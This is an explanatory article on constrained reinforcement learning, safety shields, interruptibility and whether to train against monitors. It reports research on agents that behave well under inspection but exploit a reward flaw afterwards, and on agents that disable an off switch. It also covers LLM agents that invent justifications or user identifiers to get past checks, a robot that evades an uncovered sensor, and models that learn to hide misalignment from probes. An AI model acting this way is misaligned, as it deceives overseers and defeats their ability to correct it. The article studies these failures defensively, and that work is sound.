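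Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). This holds even though expected return is a non-concave function of the policy's action probabilities. Their theorem covers continuous states and actions. Altman (1998) had earlier studied the Lagrangian approach for problems with countably many states.

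The proof describes a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupation measure ρ(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The expected return is the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. Any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, whose return and cost are the same weighted averages of the original returns and costs. In the finite case, if ρ is the averaged measure, this policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in s.

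A designer can thus reach every combination of return and cost on the straight line between those of two policies. The curve of best return against allowed cost is therefore concave, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then gives a duality gap of zero. In the robot's case, the dual value for a given λ is the best of the three penalised rewards plus 0.1λ. This equals 7 at λ = 10, 6.5 at λ = 15 and 7 at λ = 20. The minimum is 6.5, which equals the mixed policy's return.

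Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They add that many networks in use do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action. Such a network could not steer left around a building half the time and right the other half, since the mean of those two actions leads into the building.

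The result also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) covers the case where designers know only a range for the environment's probabilities and want the limit to hold in the worst case. It gives an example in which the gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

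### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

A zero gap means that the dual problem gives the correct optimal value, 6.5 for the robot, but finding a policy that achieves it can still be difficult. At λ = 15, Middle has a penalised reward of 8 − 15 × 0.2 = 5. Slow also has a penalised reward of 5, as does every mixture of the two, so the penalised reward doesn't distinguish the optimal half-and-half policy from the others. A robot that always took Middle would spill twice as often as allowed, and one that always took Slow would give up 1.5 units of reward.

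The difficulty is common because a constrained problem may have no deterministic optimal policy, whereas an ordinary problem with one reward always has one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. But if the opponent can respond, only choosing each move with equal probability is safe, just as only the half-and-half policy leaves λ unchanged.

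In a finite problem with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. Operators may still object to a robot that chooses its route by chance, because its decisions are harder to explain and reproduce. If the robot had to take the same route every time, a limit of 0.1 would leave only Slow. In larger problems, even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

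This difficulty also arises in training. In the robot's run above, λ settled around 15, but the policy kept switching between Middle and Slow, so an engineer who stopped at any round would get one or the other. Tessler and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions, their updates to the policy and the multiplier converge to a policy that meets the constraint. The multiplier is usually updated more slowly than the policy, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* challenges this choice with a simulation of one state and two actions. The policy kept swinging between its extremes when the multiplier was slower, but settled on the correct mixture, after some oscillation, when the policy was slower. Ramirez and colleagues instead damp the multiplier's movements, which was enough to find the right answer in their cosine example at every limit they tested.

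### A patrol task that no fixed weighting solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of the problem. In its monitoring task, an agent moves between a base and two regions, A and B, like a guard patrolling a site. From the base it must go to A or B, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and its goal is to spend as much time as possible at the base.

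The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour with a single reward function that gives 1 for each step at the base, λ_A for each step in A and λ_B for each step in B.

| Weights | What maximises the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base as often as possible | Half the time at the base, so at least one region gets too little |
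| λ_A above 1 and above λ_B | Stay in A | No time in B |
| λ_B above 1 and above λ_A | Stay in B | No time in A |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Every policy earns the same |

The optimal multipliers are the pair in the last row. The right policy maximises the reward weighted by these multipliers, but so does a policy that never leaves A. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constraints can specify tasks that weighted rewards cannot.

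Instead of randomising, an agent with a memory could repeat the cycle base, A, A, base, B, B, which also gives each place a third of the time. A designer could reward each correct step of this cycle if the state recorded the agent's position in it, but would first have to work out the cycle.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multipliers themselves as the memory. They add λ to the state, so that the agent learns what to do for each possible pair of weights. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, since each pair defines one reward. After training, the agent keeps updating the multipliers while it works:

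$$\lambda_A\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_A+\eta\,[\tfrac13-\text{share of recent time in A}]\big)$$

The rule for B has the same form. If the agent has spent too little time in A, λ_A rises until staying in A becomes the best action. Time spent in A then lowers λ_A, and the agent leaves. As long as λ_A stays above zero, it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall in A.

The method therefore works by switching between policies, none of which solves the task alone. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this behaviour meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased measurements, and the existence of a policy that meets every requirement by some margin. In their simulation of the patrol, the agent alternated between always leaving A and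 always staying there, and its overall share of time in A was exactly one third.

The measurements must continue after training, because the agent needs them to update λ. A delivery robot that used this method would have to keep its spill sensor while in service. An alternative is to save every policy from training and draw one at random each time, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider that impractical for large networks.

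### What a limit on an average permits

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many episodes and places no bound on any one of them. If the robot makes ten spills in 100 deliveries, the average is the same whether the spills are spread across many deliveries or concentrated in a few.

| Measure | Ten deliveries with one spill each | One delivery with ten spills |
|---|---|---|
| Average spills per delivery | 0.1 | 0.1 |
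| Most spills in one delivery | 1 | 10 |
| Deliveries with more than one spill | 0% | 1% |
| Average number of spills above one per delivery | 0 | 0.09 |

Both groups meet a limit of 0.1 on the average. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) also consider limits on each of the other three measures: the worst case, the probability of exceeding a threshold and the expected excess over it.

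One way to enforce a limit on total cost is to add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise the agent only in episodes whose total cost exceeds the threshold. The agent needs the running total because what it can safely do next depends on how much more cost it can incur before exceeding the threshold. With an infinite penalty, the best policy never exceeds the threshold, provided that some policy can achieve this.

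A finite penalty is enough to limit the probability of more than one spill in a delivery. Suppose the best unrestricted policy earns an average reward of 10 per delivery, and the best policy that never spills more than once per delivery earns 5. The second policy incurs no penalties, so the policy that training finds must earn at least 5 after penalties. Since it can earn at most 10 before penalties, its expected penalty is at most 5. If every spill in a delivery with more than one is penalised by 500, each such delivery is penalised by more than 500. Such deliveries can make up at most 5/500, or 1%, of the total.

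Averaging can also hide violations within an episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple control system in which one variable should never rise above zero. If the limit applies only to the variable's total over time, the best controller lets it rise above zero at the second time step, because negative values at other times more than offset it. The limit on the total is slack, so its multiplier is zero and does nothing to prevent the violation. Li and colleagues suggest counting only the positive part of the variable, so that negative values cannot offset positive ones. Discounting causes a related problem, since with γ = 0.9 a spill at step 20 counts only 0.12 times as much as one at the start.

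An agent can even offset costs in one situation against savings in another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two starting states. In the left state, the agent can stay put or make a profitable move with a cost of 1. In the right state, it automatically receives a credit of 1 against its costs. Only the first step counts, and the average cost must not exceed zero. An agent that always starts on the left can never make the move without breaking this limit. If it starts on the left in only 60% of episodes, it can make the move in two thirds of those episodes, because the credits from the other 40% cover the cost. The people affected by the move may not benefit from those credits.

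The limit also applies to the policy that training is meant to reach, and policies along the way may exceed it. Belouadah and colleagues attribute much of this to a delay in the multiplier λ, which rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. The robot exceeded its limit of 0.1 spills per delivery in each of the first 23 training rounds, with 0.5 spills per delivery in the first five.

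## The view that limits should be enforced outside the learner

An agent trained under a constraint learns about a limit by breaking it, as the delivery robot did. The owner may not mind if the robot is carrying milk, but if it is carrying acid, the owner needs a limit that holds on every delivery, including the first, when the robot has learned nothing. Supporters of shielding conclude that such a limit should not depend on learning. They put a shield between the agent and its environment to check each action before it takes effect.

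A shield that blocks every route with any risk of a spill leaves the robot only the Slow route, which earns 5 per delivery, compared with 6.5 under the average limit. In exchange, the limit applies to every delivery rather than to the average, and it holds however badly training goes.

### Building a shield

Barring two of three routes takes no calculation, but it is harder to identify actions that do no harm now but make a later violation unavoidable, such as driving fast towards a cliff. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for finding these actions in advance. Its running example is a hot-water tank whose controller opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to learn which water levels save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least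 three seconds.

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. Part of the tank's rule is

$$G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;G(\text{level}<100)\;\wedge\;G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

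The last part requires that a valve stay closed for two more steps after it closes. A program turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and enters an error state when they break the rule.

The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment, which describes what can happen but not how likely it is. In this model, between 0 and 1 litres flow out of the tank each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model leaves out energy use because the rule does not mention it.

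The program then combines the automaton and the model into a game. At each step the environment can make any move the model permits, and the controller responds with a valve position. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. To solve the game, the program starts with all states that do not break the rule. It removes any state from which the environment can force the controller out of the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. The states that are left are called the winning region. The tank's game has 602 states, and most are in the winning region.

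The shield allows an action only if that action is sure to lead to another state in the winning region. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while nothing flowed out.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds as long as the real environment behaves only in ways the model includes, and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, according to the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent did afterwards.

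### Removing actions or replacing them

A shield can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses, which is called action masking or preemptive shielding. The agent then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fewer actions, so the usual convergence proofs apply, provided the agent can observe whatever the shield tracks, such as the time since a valve last moved.

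Alternatively, a post-posed shield lets the agent choose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This also works on a policy that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

Replacement is harder when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor, because nobody can list all the safe ones. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer that changes the proposed action as little as possible. It relies on a model, fitted before training, that predicts a safety signal c one step ahead as c + gᵀa. Here a is the action and g, which a neural network computes from the state, measures how strongly the action affects the signal. If the agent proposes action μ and the limit is C, the layer carries out

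$$a^*=\mu-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{g^\top\mu+c-C}{g^\top g}\Big)$$

Suppose a data centre is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, and each unit of cooling that the agent switches off adds 2 degrees. The agent proposes switching off 0.8 units, which would bring the temperature to 25.6°C. Then λ = 0.6/4 = 0.15, and the layer reduces the action to 0.8 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.5, which gives exactly 25°C. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, as in constrained training, but the layer recalculates it for every action. The formula assumes that at most one limit binds at a time.

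Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship within boundaries. With the layer, the agent never crossed a boundary in ten training runs per task. Agents that instead received a penalty near the boundaries crossed them in a significant share of episodes, at all six widths of penalty zone that the researchers tried. The researchers did not vary the size of the penalty, so a larger one might have done better. The result for the layer also excludes any crossings during the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that they used to fit the model.

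### Shields that tolerate some risk

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues block any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. In an unpredictable environment, this can rule out almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. For each action a, a program computes p(a), the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

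$$\delta\,p(a)\le\min_{a'}p(a')$$

where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a risk of 1%, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never stuck.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned in small mazes. These are averages over 300 training episodes:

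| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but the shielded agent rarely or never won against three or four ghosts. Ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

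This kind of shield also does not keep the total risk below a stated level, because p(a) assumes safe behaviour afterwards, but the agent may take a slightly risky action at every step. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for a limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

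Their proof uses a small example in which a coin flip sends an agent into a left or a right corridor. Each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the designer accepts a 50% risk of crashing. An agent that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes. The shield's decision depends only on which corridor the agent is in. If it allows both shortcuts, it fails to stop the agent that always crashes, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit.

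Heck and colleagues offer two compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in situations that did not arise, and an optimistic shield assumes that it would have behaved as safely as possible. In their tests, the pessimistic shield allowed no more than a shield with zero tolerance, while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. The optimistic shield also does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. They also build shields that start strict and permit more as they record more of the agent's choices, without ever letting the agent exceed the limit. These variants are unnecessary when the limit is zero, because the original kind of shield then provides both guarantees. Shields are therefore better suited to bans than to tolerances such as 0.1 spills per delivery.

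### What the agent learns under a shield

The agent earns its reward from the actions that the shield lets through, so *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) takes the return of agent and shield together as the objective. What the agent itself learns to propose depends on how the update treats an intervention. Suppose the delivery robot's shield replaces Fast and Middle with Slow, and the robot keeps an estimated reward for each route, starting at zero. After long training, the estimates are:

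| Update after an intervention | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only the route taken | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Also credit the proposed route with the reward received | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Also give the proposed route a punishment of −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |

With the first rule, the robot comes to prefer Slow only because the other estimates started low. If they had all started at 20, it would keep proposing Fast or Middle forever. The second rule gives the robot no reason to prefer Slow, which does no harm as long as the shield stays on. With the third rule, the robot learns to avoid Fast without ever taking it.

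Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training under both the second and third rules, because even punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the final policy contains none. Punishment also had a drawback in one of their experiments, in which a robot moved around a grid with an opponent. The only agent to find the best path submitted a ranking of three actions and was not punished for unsafe ones.

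A policy-gradient learner that assigns credit to the actions it proposes treats the shield as part of the environment. Its updates raise the return of the shielded system, so they can also reinforce any behaviour that gets past the shield and yields a higher reward.

### Interruptions and modified actions

A person with a stop button works like a shield that acts occasionally. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of its task, it becomes biased towards staying inside.

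Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. They compare two standard algorithms that estimate Q-values, the expected return from taking an action in a state. After action a in state s earns r and leads to s′, the algorithms move Q(s,a) towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

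Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if an operator prevents the agent from taking it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions lower its estimates.

In one example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, which is worth 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step by passing through a second state, which is worth 2. If an operator interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time, and each interruption gives zero reward, passing through that state is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to go to the second state, while Sarsa learns to avoid it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action carried out. The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start. Orseau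 and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly over policies can be fixed as easily.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions, including shields, supervisors and damaged motors. In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which earns −3.

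| Algorithm | Where it does the task | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Virtual Sarsa updates with the action its own policy would choose next, and like Q-learning it learns as if there were no supervisor. Empirical Sarsa updates with the action actually carried out. It learns that entering reality ends badly, but not that its own choice to exploit is the cause, so it goes where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. They found a policy that behaves well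 under inspection and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward function is wrong.

Ignoring modifications can also lead to bad behaviour. In another test, an agent could disable its off switch, and in a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, which made it move erratically. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. A designer can make Q-learning avoid both failures by recording the action the agent intended after drinking, so that the algorithm treats drunkenness as part of the environment.

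### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a shield is only as reliable as its model. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this as their method's main drawback, but reply that nobody can know which actions are safe without some model of their effects. The model can be much simpler than the environment, as in the tank example. Where no model exists, designers can train a neural network to act as the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that such a filter greatly reduced violations during training, though without a formal guarantee. However, an agent can learn to produce inputs that fool a learned filter, as happened in an experiment by Saunders and colleagues that Langlois and Everitt mention.

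Another objection is that an agent protected throughout training may be unsafe without its shield. *CBF-RL* (2025) tries to remove this dependence in robots. During training, it filters unsafe actions and adds a reward term that favours actions the filter would not need to correct, which puts part of the safety requirement back into the reward. A humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, could then avoid obstacles and climb stairs with the filter switched off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) points out that a filter added only after training can lead the robot into situations it never met in training. The paper also notes that filters which check one step at a time can miss failures that develop over several steps, such as a loss of balance after a push.

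### Shields for language-model agents

Language models that act through software tools, for example by booking travel, now have shields of the same kind. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a company's written manual. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic, and a program then solves a game to find which tool calls are unsafe. In the paper's example, the agent must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Without the shield, agents often invented an urgent reason. The shield checks the record of the task for one and blocks the booking if it finds none.

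Such agents often repeat a call that is only blocked, so the shield also suggests a permitted next step. Small open-weight models with the shield followed the manuals more closely than proprietary models without it. The weak point is the translation of the manual, which Anand and colleagues test on sample cases but cannot prove complete.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan and verify it against the rules before any tool call. If the shield later blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to decide how to continue. These agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives and never violated the formal rules.

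These results depend on rules that cover every harmful route to the goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after being blocked. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that software automatically approve low-risk tool calls and block unacceptable ones, and that calls no rule clearly settles be referred to a person.

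## The view that some measurements should be kept out of training

Penalties, constraints and shields can all make an agent's success depend on a measurement, and the agent can sometimes change the measurement without changing the thing being measured. Some researchers would therefore keep certain measurements out of training and use them only to assess the agent's behaviour.

### A route without a sensor

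Suppose the delivery robot can also use a service passage, which earns 9 per delivery. The robot spills 0.5 times per delivery there, as often as on Fast, but no sensor covers the passage. If the robot loses w for each recorded spill, Fast is worth 10 − 0.5w, Middle 8 − 0.2w, Slow 5, and the passage 9.

If spills are only logged, the robot takes Fast and the log is correct, as before. If spills are penalised with weight w, Fast and the passage are equally good at w = 2, where 10 − 0.5w = 9. At any higher weight the robot takes the passage, because Middle is never worth more than 8. The sensor then reads zero while true spills stay at 0.5. The owner loses 1 unit of speed reward per delivery, gets cargo that is no cleaner, and no longer knows about the spills.

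Constraining the reading fails in the same way. With a limit of 0.1 recorded spills, the robot does best by taking Fast on 20% of deliveries and the passage on the rest. The multiplier settles at 2, compared with 15 when there was no passage, so an engineer who checked it would conclude that the limit reduces reward only slightly. A shield that blocks every route with recorded spills removes Fast and Middle, and the robot then chooses the passage over Slow.

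| Use of the sensor reading | Best policy | Speed reward | Recorded spills | True spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Fast | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty with w above 2 | Passage | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Limit of 0.1 | Passage 80%, Fast 20% | 9.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shield | Passage | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

An owner who knows about the passage can install a sensor there or close it to robots. The argument concerns gaps that nobody has noticed, which an agent may find because it tries many actions and repeats those that are rewarded. Keeping the sensor out of training does not make it accurate. If the passage earned 11, the robot would take it even with no penalty in training, and the log would show zero, but the missing sensor would not have influenced the choice.

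### When an agent has an incentive to change a measurement

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test for such incentives. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that contains the agent's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and the other relevant variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the one directly affects the other. When the robot's owner penalises recorded spills, the main chain is

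$$\text{route}\rightarrow\text{spills}\rightarrow\text{reading}\rightarrow\text{reward}$$

The route also affects the reward directly, through speed, and the reading directly, because the passage has no sensor.

A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by setting it at will. That is not enough for an incentive, because the variable may be out of reach. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an instrumental control incentive, which exists for a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*,

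$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o]$$

for some decision d. Here o is what the agent observes and U is its utility. U with the subscript X_d is the utility if X took the value it would have under d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same.

At w = 10 the robot takes the passage and earns 9. It would earn only 4 on the same route if the reading were 0.5, as it is on Fast, so it has an incentive to control the reading. If the owner only logs spills, the robot takes Fast and earns 10 whatever the reading is, so it has no such incentive.

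The arrows alone show where an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. A designer can apply this criterion before knowing any numbers, but it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it is reliable only if the arrows are correct. An owner who had overlooked the passage would omit the arrow from route to reading, and the diagram would then show spilling less as the robot's only way to lower the reading.

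A measurement can also affect reward through people's decisions. Suppose engineers withdraw robots with bad logs, and a robot's return covers months of deliveries. The reading then affects later rewards, although the reward formula does not mention it. The robot in the example avoids this only because each episode is a single delivery.

Similarly, a system that recommends posts may be rewarded for the number of clicks, but posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click on. The recommender can therefore increase its reward by making users' opinions more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing a user's opinions would earn no extra reward. The posts might still change opinions as a side effect, but such effects are deliberately excluded from the definition of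 an incentive.

### Removing the incentive without hiding the variable

The recommender's reward never included opinions, so leaving a quantity out of the reward is sometimes not enough. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting the path in the calculation that trains the agent. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, as political beliefs may be. The training calculation scores each action a by

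$$U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

where Z is the delicate variable and Z_ā is the value it would take if the agent chose a default action ā. The agent's own effect on Z therefore never counts towards its score, but it can still observe Z and respond to it.

In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An agent with the usual objective pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific calculation treats the person as still on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent observes this and takes the short path. An agent that could not observe the person could not adapt this way.

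Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the default value. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold the variable at its present value. Over more than one time step, experiments alone cannot determine the effects the method needs, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

The method also requires the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

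For the robot, the delicate variable could be whether a sensor covers the route. Training would penalise the robot for the spills a sensor would have recorded if one had been there. At w = 10, the passage would be worth 9 − 5 = 4 and Middle would be worth 6, so the robot would take Middle. But the designer would need a simulator that predicts spills in the passage, and a designer who had one would already know about the problem.

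### Training against a test and validating on it

A measurement that stays out of training helps only if people act on it. They can use it for validation and discard any finished model that fails. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells a 2025 example by the researcher Matt MacDermott in which validation works much better than training against the same test.

Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an AI system, and 10% of the ideas produce aligned models, meaning models that pursue what their developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. For 100 ideas, the expected results are:

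| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures and try another idea | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Penalise failure during training | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. If A means that a model is aligned and T that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

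Passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 (10%) into even odds (50%). Training against the test raises the pass rate of misaligned models to nearly 100%, so a pass then leaves the probability of alignment near 10%. The 10% is less certain than the 50%, because it assumes that training makes a small change that hides misalignment rather than a larger one that removes it.

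The calculation for validation also assumes that attempts are independent, but the same researchers produce the ideas and the training runs have much in common. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. A model that passes after one failure has a 10% chance, and one that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. A developer who kept trying until something passed would end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. Under this assumption, the number of failures is as informative as the final pass.

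Another objection is that aligned models may be rarer and tests less accurate. If 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. If the tests' errors were independent, passing seven such tests would multiply the odds of alignment by 128 and raise the chance to 56%. But tests that look for the same signs of misalignment are likely to make the same mistakes.

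Validation also costs more. Only 18 of the 100 models in the original example pass, so developers need between five and six training runs on average to get a model that passes. A company that could afford only one run would have an 82% chance of getting a model that fails.

Training on a test might also increase the share of aligned models. If it raised that share to 60% but made the test useless, developers would still end up with a higher share than the 50% they get by using the test for validation. Which use is better therefore depends on whether training improves the models more than it weakens the test.

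### Which measurements to hold back

The strictest position is that developers should never train on the tools they use to examine a model's reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique" and would train only on a model's final output.

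John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further and argues that because RLHF trains a model to produce answers that look good to people, it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. If he is right, an exception that allows training on final outputs needs its own justification.

Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* starts from the same observation but argues against ruling out internal measurements. Nanda argues that all training uses some proxy for good behaviour, so objecting only when the proxy comes from inside the model is an "isolated demand for rigor". He adds that internal measurements might help answer questions that outputs cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

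Bronson Schoen replies, in a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that developers need to keep a detector they have not trained on. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought that produced it, and then the network's internal activity. If they train on the internal activity as well and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no independent way to tell whether the model has improved or learned to hide the problem. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a network's internals, and that the others may still work if training breaks one.

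Much of this disagreement is about how similar the tools' failures are. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is lying. Nanda expects that developers who train a model against a fixed probe could probably train a new probe that works. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe regularly, say every 100 steps, because the model may then lose any internal signal that a probe could detect. But regular retraining would probably also make the probe more effective at changing the model's behaviour.

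The robot's owner has the same choice, and could train the robot on the sensor's readings while keeping a scale at the destination for checking. The penalty would still lead the robot into the passage, but the scale would show that cargo was missing. A second sensor with the same gap in coverage would not detect the loss.

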